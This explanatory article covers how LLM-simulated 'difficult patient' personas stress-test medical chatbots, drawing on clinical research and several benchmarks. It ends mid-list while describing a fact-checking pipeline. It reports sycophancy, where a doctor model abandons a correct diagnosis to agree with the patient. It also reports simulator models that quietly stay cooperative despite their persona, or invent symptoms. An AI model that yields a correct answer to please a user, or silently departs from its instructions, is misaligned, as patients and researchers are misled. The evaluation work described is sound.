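# Difficult-patient personas as tests of medical chatbots: distrustful, impatient, overanxious and overly positive patients

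## Difficult patients, medical chatbots and simulated consultations

Medical chatbots are programs that question people about their health and offer a diagnosis or advice. Most now run on large language models. Researchers can test such a chatbot by having it interview a simulated patient, a second language model instructed to act as someone who is ill. They can give the simulated patient a persona, a written description of how it behaves that is separate from the medical facts of the case. This lets them check whether a chatbot that handles a clear, cooperative patient can also handle one who distrusts it, hurries it, exaggerates the symptoms or plays them down.

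Suppose a 61-year-old man in the first hour of a heart attack describes his symptoms to a chatbot. If he is cooperative, he may write, "I've had a heavy pressure in my chest for about forty minutes. It runs down my left arm and I'm sweating." If he is relentlessly cheerful, he may describe the same heart attack as "Touch of indigestion, I think. My wife worries more than I do." When the chatbot asks whether the pain goes anywhere else, he says his arm is a bit stiff, but he was gardening yesterday. He hasn't quite lied, but a chatbot that accepts his account could plausibly attribute his symptoms to a heavy lunch and a strained muscle.

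### Why exam questions miss the problem

The chatbot's task in that exchange is to take a history, which means asking the patient about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances before any examination or test. A clinician uses the answers to build a differential diagnosis, the short list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and chooses further questions to shorten or reorder the list. For chest discomfort, the list might include a heart attack, acid reflux and a pulled muscle, and asking about sweating or arm pain helps to tell them apart. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) write in *PatientSim* that about 80 per cent of diagnoses rest on the history alone. That figure goes back to studies from 1975 and 1992, before much of today's scanning and laboratory testing, so it may overstate the present share. But a chatbot that can't examine patients or order blood tests still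 has to rely almost entirely on the history.

Exam-style tests of medical knowledge leave out this stage. A typical question gives the patient's age, complaint, past illnesses and test results in one paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The question's writer has already taken the history, chosen the facts that matter and put them into medical language. A model can therefore answer such questions very well even if, in a consultation, it would fail to ask about the left arm or would accept a breezy reply without following up. Kyung and colleagues argue this point but do not measure the gap between exam scores and interviewing skill. Their argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, because a test that supplies every fact cannot measure the ability to obtain them.

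### From actors to language models

Medical schools faced the same problem with their students decades earlier. Howard Barrows, who taught neurology, had people play patients so that he could assess how students handled a case. In 1964 he and Stephen Abrahamson published the first article on the technique, "The Programmed Patient". His colleagues were slow to accept it. According to UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows MD Introduces the 1st SP*, hosts who invited him to speak on neurology often asked him not to mention simulated patients, because they felt that "actors" lowered the dignity of medical education. His students also resisted the technique, even after the article appeared.

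Medical schools kept using the technique despite the objection, and now call such a performer a standardized patient. This is a trained human actor who plays a patient to teach or examine clinicians. "Standardized" refers to the script. Every student meets the same case, so a difference in marks should reflect a difference between students. Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, list the drawbacks of recruiting, training and booking the actors, on top of their pay. A chatbot test can call for hundreds of conversations, with each case replayed under several personas. Few research groups could hire actors for that, but a language model can replay a case as often as needed.

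In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a simulated patient from 1,500 hospital records. Twenty medical students took histories both from it and from people playing patients, through a text interface that hid which was which. The students rated the language model at least as highly as the human players on fidelity, usability and educational value. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the human players were eight trained volunteers from outside medicine, and they had to act by typing, without the voice and face that an actor relies on.

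When the clinician is a chatbot too, the test runs as a loop:

1. Researchers prepare a case record, which holds the fixed facts of the patient's illness and history, including the true diagnosis.
2. They write a persona and give it, together with the case record, to the language model that will act as the patient.
3. The doctor model, which is the chatbot under test, starts with little more than the patient's age and sex. It asks questions, and the simulated patient answers from the case record in the manner of the persona.
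4. After a set number of turns, or once it has enough to go on, the doctor model gives a diagnosis or advice.
5. The researchers compare that diagnosis with the case record. They may also calculate information coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the conversation brought out. For qualities such as empathy or clarity, a clinician or a judge model (a language model that marks the finished conversation against a rubric) gives a score.

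The researchers then rerun the same case record with a different persona. Since the illness has not changed, they can attribute a drop in the chatbot's score to the patient's manner, provided that the simulated patient changed its manner and did not invent symptoms.

Saggar and colleagues ran a small version of this loop for teaching purposes, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three roles. They took four scenarios from a mock paediatrics examination, including one with a mother who fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The doctor agent opened each conversation, the doctor and patient agents talked until one of them signalled the end, and an examiner agent marked the result. Three consultants marked the same conversations. On weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the examiner agent and the consultants averaged 0.39, while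 the consultants averaged 0.33 with one another. The examiner agent's comparable score reflects the clinicians' loose agreement on what makes a good consultation as much as the agent's own quality, and four conversations are a very small sample. The clinicians also remarked that the simulated patient changed its mind more easily than real patients do. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model when the results appeared, but a simulated patient who gives up their distrust too easily is a poor test of a medical chatbot.

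### The difficult encounter

In *Taking care of the hateful patient*, Groves (1978) sorted the patients whom most physicians dread into four stereotypes: dependent clingers, entitled demanders, manipulative help-rejecters and self-destructive deniers. He excluded occasional personality clashes. He argued that a doctor's aversion is clinical information because it hints at which type the patient is and how to manage the case. Clingers, for instance, need limits on how intense a relationship they can expect. *The Difficult Patient and the Physician* (1980) objected that the trouble often lies in the relationship and not in the patient alone. In *Forty Years since "Taking Care of the Hateful Patient"*, Gunderman and Gunderman (2017) reject the word "hateful" altogether.

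Later researchers dropped that word and counted "difficult" encounters instead. *The difficult doctor?*, an analysis of survey data on physicians who report frustration with patients, puts the figure at roughly 15 per cent of encounters in adult primary care. Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues (2026), in *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Difficult Patient Encounters*, pooled the literature up to July 2025 and estimated 17 per cent of clinic patients (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 19). For history-taking, Hossain, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging history taking encounters*, estimated 19.5 per cent (interval 14.2 to 24.7). Their definition includes any encounter in which impaired communication harms the diagnostic process, so it covers a patient with dementia who insists that nothing is wrong as well as one who is rude. If people behave towards chatbots as they do towards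 doctors, a chatbot that does well only with easy patients could do poorly in somewhere between one encounter in seven and one in five.

Researchers obtain these numbers by having clinicians rate their encounters with patients. *Patients with functional gastrointestinal disorders* reports a study in which 520 German general practitioners rated 5,354 conversations on a ten-item questionnaire, scoring each item from 1 to 6. A total of 30 or more marks the relationship as difficult. The items include how much the doctor looks forward to the patient's next visit, how frustrating the doctor finds the patient, and how manipulative the patient is. "Difficult" therefore describes a clinician's view of an interaction, not a diagnosis, and a patient who is difficult for one doctor may be manageable for another. Jackson and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians rated more encounters as difficult,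 with a mean difference in experience of 3.5 years.

In the same meta-analysis, however, encounters were more likely to be difficult with patients who had anxiety (relative risk 2.1), depression (1.9) or chronic pain (1.9). Patients whom clinicians found difficult were also 1.9 times as likely to leave with unmet expectations. It is unclear whether the difficulty or the unmet expectations came first, since patients may become difficult because their doctor is not helping them.

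Hossain and colleagues describe how a challenging encounter can harm diagnosis: a novice decides that the patient is a "poor historian", cuts the interview short, and then examines and tests for the wrong things. Their review found firm evidence (level 1 on a five-level scale, where 1 is the strongest) that challenging encounters leave patients dissatisfied, but weaker evidence (level 3) that they leave doctors uncertain of the diagnosis.

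### Experiments with disruptive patients on paper

Surveys cannot separate the effects of a patient's behaviour from those of the illness, since difficult patients may have conditions that are harder to diagnose. A group in Rotterdam that included Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede avoided this problem by using short written case descriptions (vignettes) that gave the history, symptoms and examination findings. Each vignette had two versions, identical except for a few sentences on how the patient behaved.

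In the experiment that Schmidt led, 63 doctors near the end of their family medicine training diagnosed six cases: pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, inflammation of the brain, an overactive thyroid, appendicitis and alcoholic pancreatitis. Each doctor read one version of each case, three with a difficult patient and three with a neutral one. Medical Xpress' *'Difficult' patients increase doctors' misdiagnosis risk regardless of case complexity* (2016) describes the difficult patients as a demanding patient, an aggressive one, one who questioned the doctor's competence, one who ignored advice, one who expected not to be taken seriously and one who was utterly helpless. Two general practitioners, who did not know which version a doctor had read, marked each answer as right, partly right or wrong.

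Mean accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for difficult ones. The doctors spent about as long on both, so haste does not explain the gap. When they reviewed each case and listed the findings for and against their diagnosis, accuracy rose by a similar amount for both kinds of patient, so the gap remained. Medical Xpress reports that doctors made 42 per cent more errors with difficult patients in complex cases and 6 per cent more in simple ones. This difference deserves less weight than the overall result because the interaction between the patient's behaviour and the complexity of the case was not statistically significant.

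Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2016), in *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, investigated why doctors diagnose difficult patients less accurately. They gave 74 internal medicine residents eight vignettes, again half difficult and half neutral, and added patients who threatened the doctor or alleged discrimination. Accuracy was 0.51 for neutral patients and 0.41 for difficult ones, the same ten-point drop. After each diagnosis, the residents wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 29.8 per cent of the clinical findings from the difficult versions and 32.5 per cent from the neutral ones. For the patients' behaviours, the figures were 25.5 and 17.9 per cent. Mamede and colleagues conclude that doctors use part of their mental resources on the behaviour and have less left for the medical problem. This is plausible, but recall of clinical findings differed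 by less than three points, and a resident who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may forget the findings that do not fit it. The drop in accuracy is better supported, because the versions were randomly assigned and the drop appeared in two separate groups of doctors, though all of them were trainees reading text.

In an editorial on the two experiments, Donald Redelmeier and Edward Etchells suggested computer-assisted diagnosis as one possible safeguard, and a program at least does not get angry with patients. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) later gave the same vignettes to ChatGPT in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*. When the patient was difficult, the accuracy of version 4.0 fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on the six family-medicine vignettes and from 0.63 to 0.50 on the other eight. Each drop amounts to about one case, and the older version 3.5 did not do worse on the family-medicine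 set, so the results are weak evidence of the size of any effect and even weaker evidence about current models. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT treated the behaviour as a symptom and tried to find a disease that fit it, so a chatbot may misdiagnose a rude patient for quite different reasons than a tired resident would.

All of these vignettes, like exam questions, give the reader every fact from the start. The doctors lost ten points even though no patient had withheld anything. In a live consultation, a difficult patient can also do harm by leaving out facts, refusing to answer questions or mentioning the important symptom among a dozen trivial ones. Simulated patients let researchers study these effects on chatbots.

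Four personas recur in this research, and Kyung and colleagues give a script for each. The distrustful patient doubts the doctor's knowledge and motives, refuses to answer questions that seem unnecessary, and trusts friends or websites more than the doctor. The impatient patient wants a direct answer immediately and is annoyed by repetition, delay and small talk. The overanxious patient describes minor discomforts as severe, fears a grave illness and keeps asking for reassurance. The overly positive patient stays cheerful and describes even significant symptoms as mild or passing.

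The distrustful patient closely resembles the patient in the Rotterdam vignettes who questions the doctor's competence. The overly positive patient has no counterpart there, and a general practitioner filling in the German questionnaire might well look forward to this patient's next visit. A patient like the cheerful man with the heart attack doesn't frustrate anyone, so the doctor gets no warning that something is missing from the history.

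## How a patient persona is written

A persona usually starts as an adjective, such as "distrustful" or "impatient". The adjective alone doesn't specify what such a patient would do, so a language model may play a cooperative patient with a sharper tone. *PSYCHE* (2025) describes this problem with simulated psychiatric patients. A prototype with a basic prompt behaved differently from real patients, so the researchers had to spell out that a "not cooperative" patient avoids questions and gives inappropriate answers, and that patients do not have their symptoms organized as in a case record.

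### Rules for six personalities

In PatientSim, Kyung and colleagues describe each personality with two to four rules of behaviour instead of an adjective. Besides the four difficult personalities, they define a verbose patient and a neutral one, who serves as the baseline. Their prompt ends with a one-line reminder of the persona to keep the model in character through a long consultation.

| Personality | Rules (paraphrased) | Closing reminder (paraphrased) |
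|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Answer briefly and directly; show no noticeable emotion | Has no distinctive traits |
| Distrustful | Doubt the doctor's knowledge; suspect the motive behind questions; refuse questions that seem unnecessary; contradict the doctor by citing friends, websites or past experience | Questions the doctor's expertise |
| Impatient | Show irritation when the talk drags or repeats itself; demand quick, plain answers; resent delays, small talk and digressions | Is easily irritated |
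| Overanxious | Describe minor discomforts dramatically, as if severe; keep voicing fear of grave illness; ask repeatedly for confirmation that it is nothing serious or rare; move from one imagined illness to the next | Worries too much and exaggerates symptoms |
| Overly positive | Treat medical concerns as insignificant; report significant symptoms as mild or temporary; stay cheerful even in pain | Sees health problems as minor and plays them down |
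| Verbose | Answer even simple questions at length; dwell on personal experiences; avoid exaggerated emotion and repeated phrases; make it hard for the doctor to steer | Talks a lot |

Some of the reminders are narrower than the rules. Under the rules, a distrustful patient should refuse to answer questions that seem unnecessary, but the reminder covers only doubts about the doctor's expertise. A model that gives more weight to the last line than to the earlier rules could argue with the doctor and still answer everything. The rules also leave much to the model's judgement, such as which questions "seem unnecessary" and how mildly a patient may describe a severe symptom.

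The persona is one part of the prompt, which begins with a case record of 24 items, ranging from pain score and current medicines to occupation and insurance. Kyung and colleagues took the records from real emergency visits and used a language model to fill in plausible lifestyle details where these were missing. The 13 guidelines after the persona apply to every patient and include using everyday language and revealing details gradually. A patient may speak for up to three sentences at a time, or eight if verbose.

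Two guidelines in PatientSim's prompt conflict. One requires the patient's answers to match the case record, apart from "minor persona-based variations". Another has the patient minimise or exaggerate medical information, or even deny answers, to suit the personality. The personas can therefore change the information the doctor model receives, as well as the tone, and the prompt sets no clear limit on this. Kyung and colleagues checked factual accuracy only with the neutral personality, so they did not measure how far the other personalities' answers depart from the record.

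The case record in the prompt also includes the diagnosis. Kyung and colleagues include it to indicate how ill the patient is, and they forbid the patient to reveal it. The diagnosis could still affect some personas. An overanxious patient has to voice fears of life-threatening disease, and a model with "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) in its instructions may well produce that fear. An overly positive patient could play down the symptoms that matter most. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by withholding the diagnosis from the model that writes the patient's replies.

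### Why conversational styles replaced personality traits

Some earlier simulators based their patients on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). In *PIORS*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these traits to create patients for a simulated hospital reception desk. They sampled traits from more than a million responses to an online personality questionnaire and classed each as high, moderate or low. They picked two adjectives for each high or low trait. GPT-4o then turned the adjectives, along with details such as age and education, into a written profile.

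This method has an advantage in that its mix of personalities follows a large sample of people, though not of patients. But if it produces a woman who is high in neuroticism and low in agreeableness, those scores do not determine whether she will mention the pain in her arm. That depends on what GPT-4o generates, either when it writes the profile or when it plays the patient. If she does not mention it, a researcher reading the transcript cannot tell whether the model followed the persona or departed from it.

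Kyung and colleagues rejected the Big Five on similar grounds. They argue that its traits are broad and influence a consultation only indirectly, whereas a conversational style shows directly in what the patient says. They adapted the idea of using styles from research on psychotherapy. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), which simulates patients for training therapists, has six styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangent and pleasing. Its verbose patient elaborates on personal experiences and has difficulty letting the therapist guide the conversation. PatientSim's verbose patient behaves almost the same way with a doctor.

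When a persona is defined by a style, a reader can check the transcript against the style's rules. It is much easier to see whether the patient cited a friend to contradict the doctor than whether the patient was low in agreeableness. Kyung and colleagues assigned their personas at random, so the mix does not reflect how common each kind of patient is.

### How four axes give 37 personas

PatientSim defines personas on four axes: six personalities, three levels of language proficiency (basic, intermediate and advanced), high or low recall of medical history, and a normal or highly confused mental state. Patients with a normal mental state can have any combination of the other three traits, which gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 personas. Kyung and colleagues include only one highly confused patient, who has a neutral personality, intermediate English and high recall, bringing the total to 37.

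Kyung and colleagues limited confusion because it makes the other axes hard to judge. A highly confused patient misunderstands questions, forgets events and may seem anxious or aggressive, so an observer cannot tell confusion from weak English, poor recall or a difficult personality. When they made a set of normal patients highly confused and changed nothing else, a judge model's rating of how well the patients portrayed their assigned personality fell from 3.90 to 3.62 out of 4, and the ratings for language and recall also fell. The same problem could affect some of the 36 combinations they kept, because a patient with basic English speaks in short phrases and an impatient one may do so too.

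The confused patient is also the only one with a schedule for changing during the conversation. The patient starts out dazed and becomes noticeably clearer every four or five turns if the doctor gives reassurance. The difficult personalities have no such schedule, so it is unclear whether a distrustful patient may come to trust a doctor model that explains itself well.

Other researchers have reused these personas because the persona text is separate from the case. *MoBayes* (2026) attaches PatientSim's axes to a different collection of case records, and *DischargeBench* (2026) adapts some of the personalities for patients who are going home from hospital. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) changed the rules because PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis where real patients would not. In the revised version, high recall covers only past medical history, and the patient describes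 current symptoms less specifically. Patients with advanced English tend to diagnose themselves instead of describing their symptoms, and verbose patients bury the missing details in irrelevant talk. Clinicians found the revised patients more realistic. The changes to recall and English proficiency leave the personality rules alone but could make any patient harder to interview. Two research groups could therefore use the same rules for a personality such as "overanxious" and still produce patients who differ in difficulty.

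### Grading the behaviour

A PatientSim patient is either overanxious or not, whereas Mansouri and colleagues use a scale. They define six kinds of communication noise, or barriers between what is true of the patient and what the doctor hears: memory, health literacy, emotional state, communication style, social and cultural barriers, and cognitive processing, which covers the patient's reasoning and beliefs about the illness. Each kind has five levels of severity, from 0 for an ideal patient to 4 for an extreme one, and each level has its own instruction.

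On the emotional scale, for example, a level 0 patient reports symptoms calmly, a level 1 patient is slightly worried, and a level 2 patient assumes the symptoms mean something serious. A level 3 patient amplifies every symptom and jumps to the worst case, and a level 4 patient panics and may claim to be dying. Six scales with five levels each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. In their main experiments, Mansouri and colleagues give each patient two of the six kinds of noise, each at level 1, 2 or 3. With 15 possible pairs and nine ways to set the levels of each pair, there are 135 possible profiles.

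A scale lets researchers find out how much anxiety a doctor model can handle before it starts to make mistakes. For this to work, each level should add more of the same behaviour, but VeriSim's levels do not always do this. On the social and cultural scale, a level 1 patient hesitates briefly over very sensitive topics, while a level 3 patient falsely denies drinking or drug use until the doctor probes with empathy. If a doctor model fails at level 3 but not at level 1, the cause may be the change from hesitation to denial rather than greater reticence.

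VeriSim's scales fit the four difficult personas unevenly. The overanxious patient corresponds roughly to level 3 on the emotional scale. That scale runs only from calm to panic, so it cannot represent the overly positive patient, who is more cheerful than the illness warrants. No scale covers impatience. The distrustful patient is split between two scales, because reluctance to disclose counts as a social and cultural barrier and accusing the doctor of incompetence is level 4 of cognitive processing.

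### Scripting the behaviour for each case

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) make the more fundamental objection that PatientSim's personas capture who the patient is rather than what the patient does. A patient with poor recall, for instance, may still cooperate fully. To find out which behaviour makes a doctor model fail, researchers need to control the behaviour itself.

Luo and colleagues define five dimensions of patient behaviour, each with a cooperative baseline and two levels of difficulty. They group the dimensions by their effect on information: the patient introduces false or distorted information ("pollution"), holds back true information ("deficit"), or has trouble getting information across ("friction").

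| Dimension | Moderate level | Extreme level | Effect on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic consistency | Occasional contradiction | Fabricating | Pollution |
| Health cognition | Partial understanding | Complete denial | Pollution |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | Withholding | Deficit |
| Attitude | Impatient | Dominant | Deficit |
| Expression | Vague | Incoherent | Friction |

A language model writes a script for each difficult behaviour in each case, referring to the facts of that case, and the researchers review it. One case is a 59-year-old man with benign positional vertigo, a harmless condition in which moving the head sets off short spells of dizziness. In the withholding script, he hides 9 of the 15 key facts until the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and reassures him. He plays down his nausea and vomiting out of embarrassment, and he leaves out what triggers the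 dizziness and how briefly it lasts because he considers them irrelevant. In the fabricating script, he says the episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later agrees that it was closer to three.

Luo and colleagues also have the patient give only the main complaint in the first turn and become difficult gradually. The disclosure dimension is a "master gate" that sets how much the patient reveals in each turn, while the other dimensions affect how the patient expresses it. Without this gate, an incoherent patient could reveal every fact in a single rambling answer.

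Their objection is fair for PatientSim's language and recall axes but less so for its personalities, because refusing to answer a question is plainly something a patient does. PatientSim's main weakness is that it does not specify which facts the patient should withhold, whereas the MedDialBench scripts do.

The scripts also have drawbacks. Withholding might hide the decisive symptom in one case and a side issue in another, so cases with the same label may not be equally difficult. The levels sometimes describe different behaviours rather than degrees of one, since a dominant patient is not simply a more impatient one. The distinction between pollution and deficit is not always clear either. Luo and colleagues classed complete denial as pollution, but concluded after their tests that it worked more like withholding.

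### What each persona does to the information

It helps to sort the four difficult personas by whether the patient gives false information or leaves information out. The overly positive patient understates the illness, while the overanxious patient overstates it and may invent symptoms. The distrustful patient withholds facts and disputes the doctor's conclusions. The impatient patient cuts the interview short.

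Most of these personas do more than one of these things. An overly positive patient may give the doctor false information by describing a severe pain as mild, or may not mention the pain at all because it doesn't seem important. An overanxious patient distorts the severity of symptoms and also uses up turns asking for reassurance. The distrustful patient combines the most, withholding information by refusing to answer questions, putting pressure on the conversation by attacking the doctor's motives, and introducing a rival diagnosis by bringing up a friend's theory.

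This makes a poor score hard to explain. Suppose a doctor model misses a heart attack in a distrustful patient. It may never have learned about the patient's arm pain, or it may have spent half the consultation defending its competence. It may also have suspected a heart attack but then accepted the patient's theory of a pulled muscle. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer to agree with the user. Better questioning would help the model learn about the arm pain but wouldn't reduce sycophancy. Information coverage narrows the possibilities, because if the arm pain appears in the transcript, the doctor model had the fact and failed to use it.

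Choosing personas more carefully can separate some of these causes in advance. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) builds five personas for the same patient from high and low levels of five attributes: medical familiarity, initial trust, concern for privacy, patience, and initiative in offering information. Two are patient, well informed and forthcoming, and differ only in their initial trust in the doctor. Another two are guarded about private matters, short of time and unfamiliar with medical language, and also differ only in initial trust. If a doctor model does worse with the less trusting persona in a pair, low trust is the likely cause, as long as the simulated patient keeps the other attributes steady.

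### One heart attack, five patients

A sample case record from Mansouri and colleagues shows how the personas can alter the facts. The patient is a 45-year-old teacher who is having a heart attack. She has severe chest pain that began two hours ago and spreads to her left arm, and she is short of breath, sweating and nauseated. She has high blood pressure and high cholesterol, takes aspirin and atorvastatin, and had a cardiac catheterisation (a procedure that examines the heart through a thin tube) in 2020.

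The table gives invented examples of how she might answer the doctor model's question "Can you tell me about the pain?" under PatientSim's neutral personality and the four difficult ones.

| Patient | Reply | What changed in the facts | What changed only in tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "It's a severe pain in my chest and it goes down my left arm. It started about two hours ago." | Nothing | Nothing |
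| Overly positive | "Oh, it's just a bit of tightness. My arm aches a little too, but I'm sure it'll pass." | Severe pain has become mild; the time of onset is missing | She sounds cheerful and unworried |
| Overanxious | "It's agony, and it's going all down my left arm. It started two hours ago and now my legs are tingling. Is it a stroke?" | She has added tingling legs, which are not in the case record | She sounds frightened and wants reassurance |
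| Distrustful | "My chest hurts. Why do you need the details? A friend of mine had this and it was a pulled muscle." | The severity, the arm pain and the time of onset are missing | She sounds suspicious and prefers her friend's explanation |
| Impatient | "Bad chest pain, left arm, two hours. Can you just tell me what it is?" | Nothing | She is curt and demands an answer |

The impatient patient gives the doctor model as much information as the neutral patient does. Any harm comes later, if the patient's impatience leads the doctor model to offer a diagnosis before asking about sweating or the catheterisation. A researcher who checked only this reply would find nothing wrong, so researchers have to measure the effect of impatience over the whole conversation.

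PatientSim's rule has the overanxious patient dramatise *minor* discomforts, but her pain really is severe, so "agony" exaggerates it only a little. The tingling legs matter more because they are a new symptom. No rule explicitly calls for one, but a patient who must move from one imagined illness to the next may need a symptom to justify the next worry. If she had a pulled muscle instead of a heart attack, the same rules would distort the severity much more. The effect of a persona therefore depends on the case as well as on the rules. In 82 of PatientSim's 170 case records, for example, the pain score is 0, so an overly positive patient has no pain score to lower.

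The line between fact and tone is not always clear. "A bit of tightness" could be a figure of speech, but the case record lists the pain as severe, so the table counts it as a changed fact. Mansouri and colleagues give an example in which a patient with chest pain answers the same question with and without noise. Without noise, the pain began exactly three days ago, on a Tuesday morning. With memory and health-literacy noise, it began "maybe last week", or perhaps the week before. They present this as a change in expression that leaves the clinical content unchanged, but the patient has moved the onset by several days, and when the pain began is one of the things a doctor needs to know about a possible heart attack.

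A persona can also add medical facts by accident. In the table, the distrustful patient cites a friend. If she had cited a sister with heart disease instead, she would have added a family history that the case record does not contain. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) runs this risk with its anxious persona, which consists of a paragraph of instructions and a sample line in which the patient has had pain for three days and mentions a father who had abdominal cancer. A model that imitates the sample too closely could give the teacher a family history of cancer and the wrong time of onset.

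### What a reproducible specification contains

Another research group should be able to build the same patient from the written description. For the distrustful version of the teacher, the description would have to cover six points:

- **Behaviours:** actions that a reader can find in the transcript, such as asking why the doctor wants to know something or citing a friend's diagnosis.
- **Severity:** how often or how strongly she does these things. "Challenges every second question" is easier to reproduce than "is very distrustful".
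- **What she may withhold:** a list of specific facts, such as the arm pain and the catheterisation. The chest pain would not be on it, since she came about that.
- **What would make her disclose it:** for instance, a direct question together with a reason for asking. Without such a condition, one model may give way at the first polite request and another may never give way.
- **When she leaves:** for instance, after the doctor model has asked the same question three times.
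- **What must never change:** the contents of the case record, including her symptoms, their time of onset, her medicines and the diagnosis.

PatientSim has no explicit rule for patients leaving the consultation. Its doctor model can ask up to 30 rounds of questions, and it ends the consultation when it has enough information or the patient declines to continue. One clinician who tried the simulator said that some patients were irritable enough to disrupt the interview and would probably leave in practice. Bao and colleagues let their simulated patients end the conversation, as one of five actions to choose from at each turn. This difference matters most for the impatient patient, because if she cannot leave, a doctor model can annoy her repeatedly and still finish taking the history.

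The last point, on what must never change, needs care because a difficult patient may say untrue things. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which simulates mental health interviews, has a workable rule that the conversation may influence what patients disclose and how they behave but should not introduce clinical facts that the case does not support. *PersonaChatBench* likewise lets its personas change how the patient communicates the case but not which clinical facts are true. Luo and colleagues deliberately depart from this rule when their patients fabricate symptoms, but they script the falsehoods and leave the underlying case unchanged. The teacher's specification could do the same by listing each false statement she is allowed to make. If she then invents a symptom that is not on the list, researchers can treat it as the simulated patient's error instead of penalising the doctor model.

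## Whether the simulator keeps to the role and the medical facts

A persona is only useful if the language model playing the patient keeps to the role and the medical facts. If a supposedly distrustful patient politely answers every question, the doctor model will look more robust than it is. The simulator can also invent medical facts, such as a symptom the patient doesn't have. A doctor model that reasons soundly from that symptom may reach a wrong diagnosis and look worse than it is.

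### Which patients the models can play

Kyung and colleagues had eight language models play PatientSim's patients, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each transcript alongside the persona and scored role fidelity from 1 to 4. The score measures how closely the model kept to the written persona, which may not resemble a real patient.

| Model playing the patient | Overanxious | Overly positive | Distrustful | Impatient |
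|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.88 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.00 | 3.94 | 2.71 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.24 | 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.71 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.00 | 3.62 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

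All eight models played anxious and cheerful patients well, but only some played distrustful or impatient ones well. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.71 on distrust and 2.18 on impatience, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.00 on both. The small Llama 3.1 8B also beat Qwen2.5-72B on both, so larger models don't necessarily play these roles better. An average can hide poor scores on the harder roles. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 3.30 over all six personalities because the easy roles raised its score.

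The scores are rough because each is an average of at most about 18 conversations, and Kyung and colleagues ran the experiment only once and reported no error bars. Gemini also scored its own performance. A difference of a few tenths therefore means little, but the gap between 1.71 and 4.00 is too wide to put down to chance.

Kyung and colleagues suggest that safety training is responsible. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid hostile output. A patient who snaps at the doctor or questions the doctor's motives resembles what that training discourages, unlike a worried or cheerful patient. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and it can't fully explain the results. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size and from the same developer, scored 2.71 and 4.00 on distrust. Researchers therefore need to check the exact version they plan to use.

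Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models when they chose a model to play the patient in MedDialBench. They had four candidates play two cases, one of lymphoma and one of haemorrhoids, with every difficult behaviour set to its extreme. They checked for nine scripted actions, such as hiding night sweats at first, admitting to a neck lump when questioned and contradicting an earlier account of the timing. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two.

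No content filter blocked any of the four. GPT-5.1 accepted the role but played a mildly reserved, cooperative patient who withheld a few things. This failure is easy to miss because the transcript reads like an ordinary consultation. As Luo and colleagues point out, it also makes the results uninterpretable, since a good score could mean either that the doctor model is robust or that the patient never became difficult.

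They also tested smaller, cheaper models on one difficult behaviour at a time. The best two averaged 0.56 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. They did worst at incoherence and fabrication, scoring between 0.15 and 0.35. Neither behaviour has to be hostile, so training models to give clear, accurate answers may explain these low scores as much as training them to avoid harmful ones.

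Luo and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 to simulate the patients and later had Qwen3-Max review 100 of the benchmark's conversations. The patient was supposed to be difficult in 70 of these, and it showed every assigned behaviour in 94.3 per cent of those 70. It showed no unassigned difficult behaviour in any of the 100. That is a good result, but it is uncertain how reliably the judge can tell whether a patient has followed its script. Luo and colleagues had compared Qwen3-Max with hand-labelled conversations only on whether a diagnosis was right and whether false information had caused an error.

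### Checking each reply before the doctor model sees it

A simulator can play its role well and still get the medical facts wrong. In one MedDialBench case, the patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigidity and confusion. The simulated patient, which had been instructed to fabricate symptoms, added a pounding headache and a sore neck. Together with the fever, these suggest meningitis, and four of the five doctor models diagnosed it. If an overanxious persona had added the same two symptoms by accident, the doctor models would have been marked wrong because of the simulator's error.

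Mansouri and colleagues try to prevent such accidents in VeriSim by checking every reply before it reaches the doctor model. The check relies on the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of linked medical vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. It works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 70B writes the patient's reply, using the conversation so far, the case record without the diagnosis, and the assigned communication noise.
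2. The same model, under a different prompt, splits the reply into separate medical claims and discards emotion and filler.
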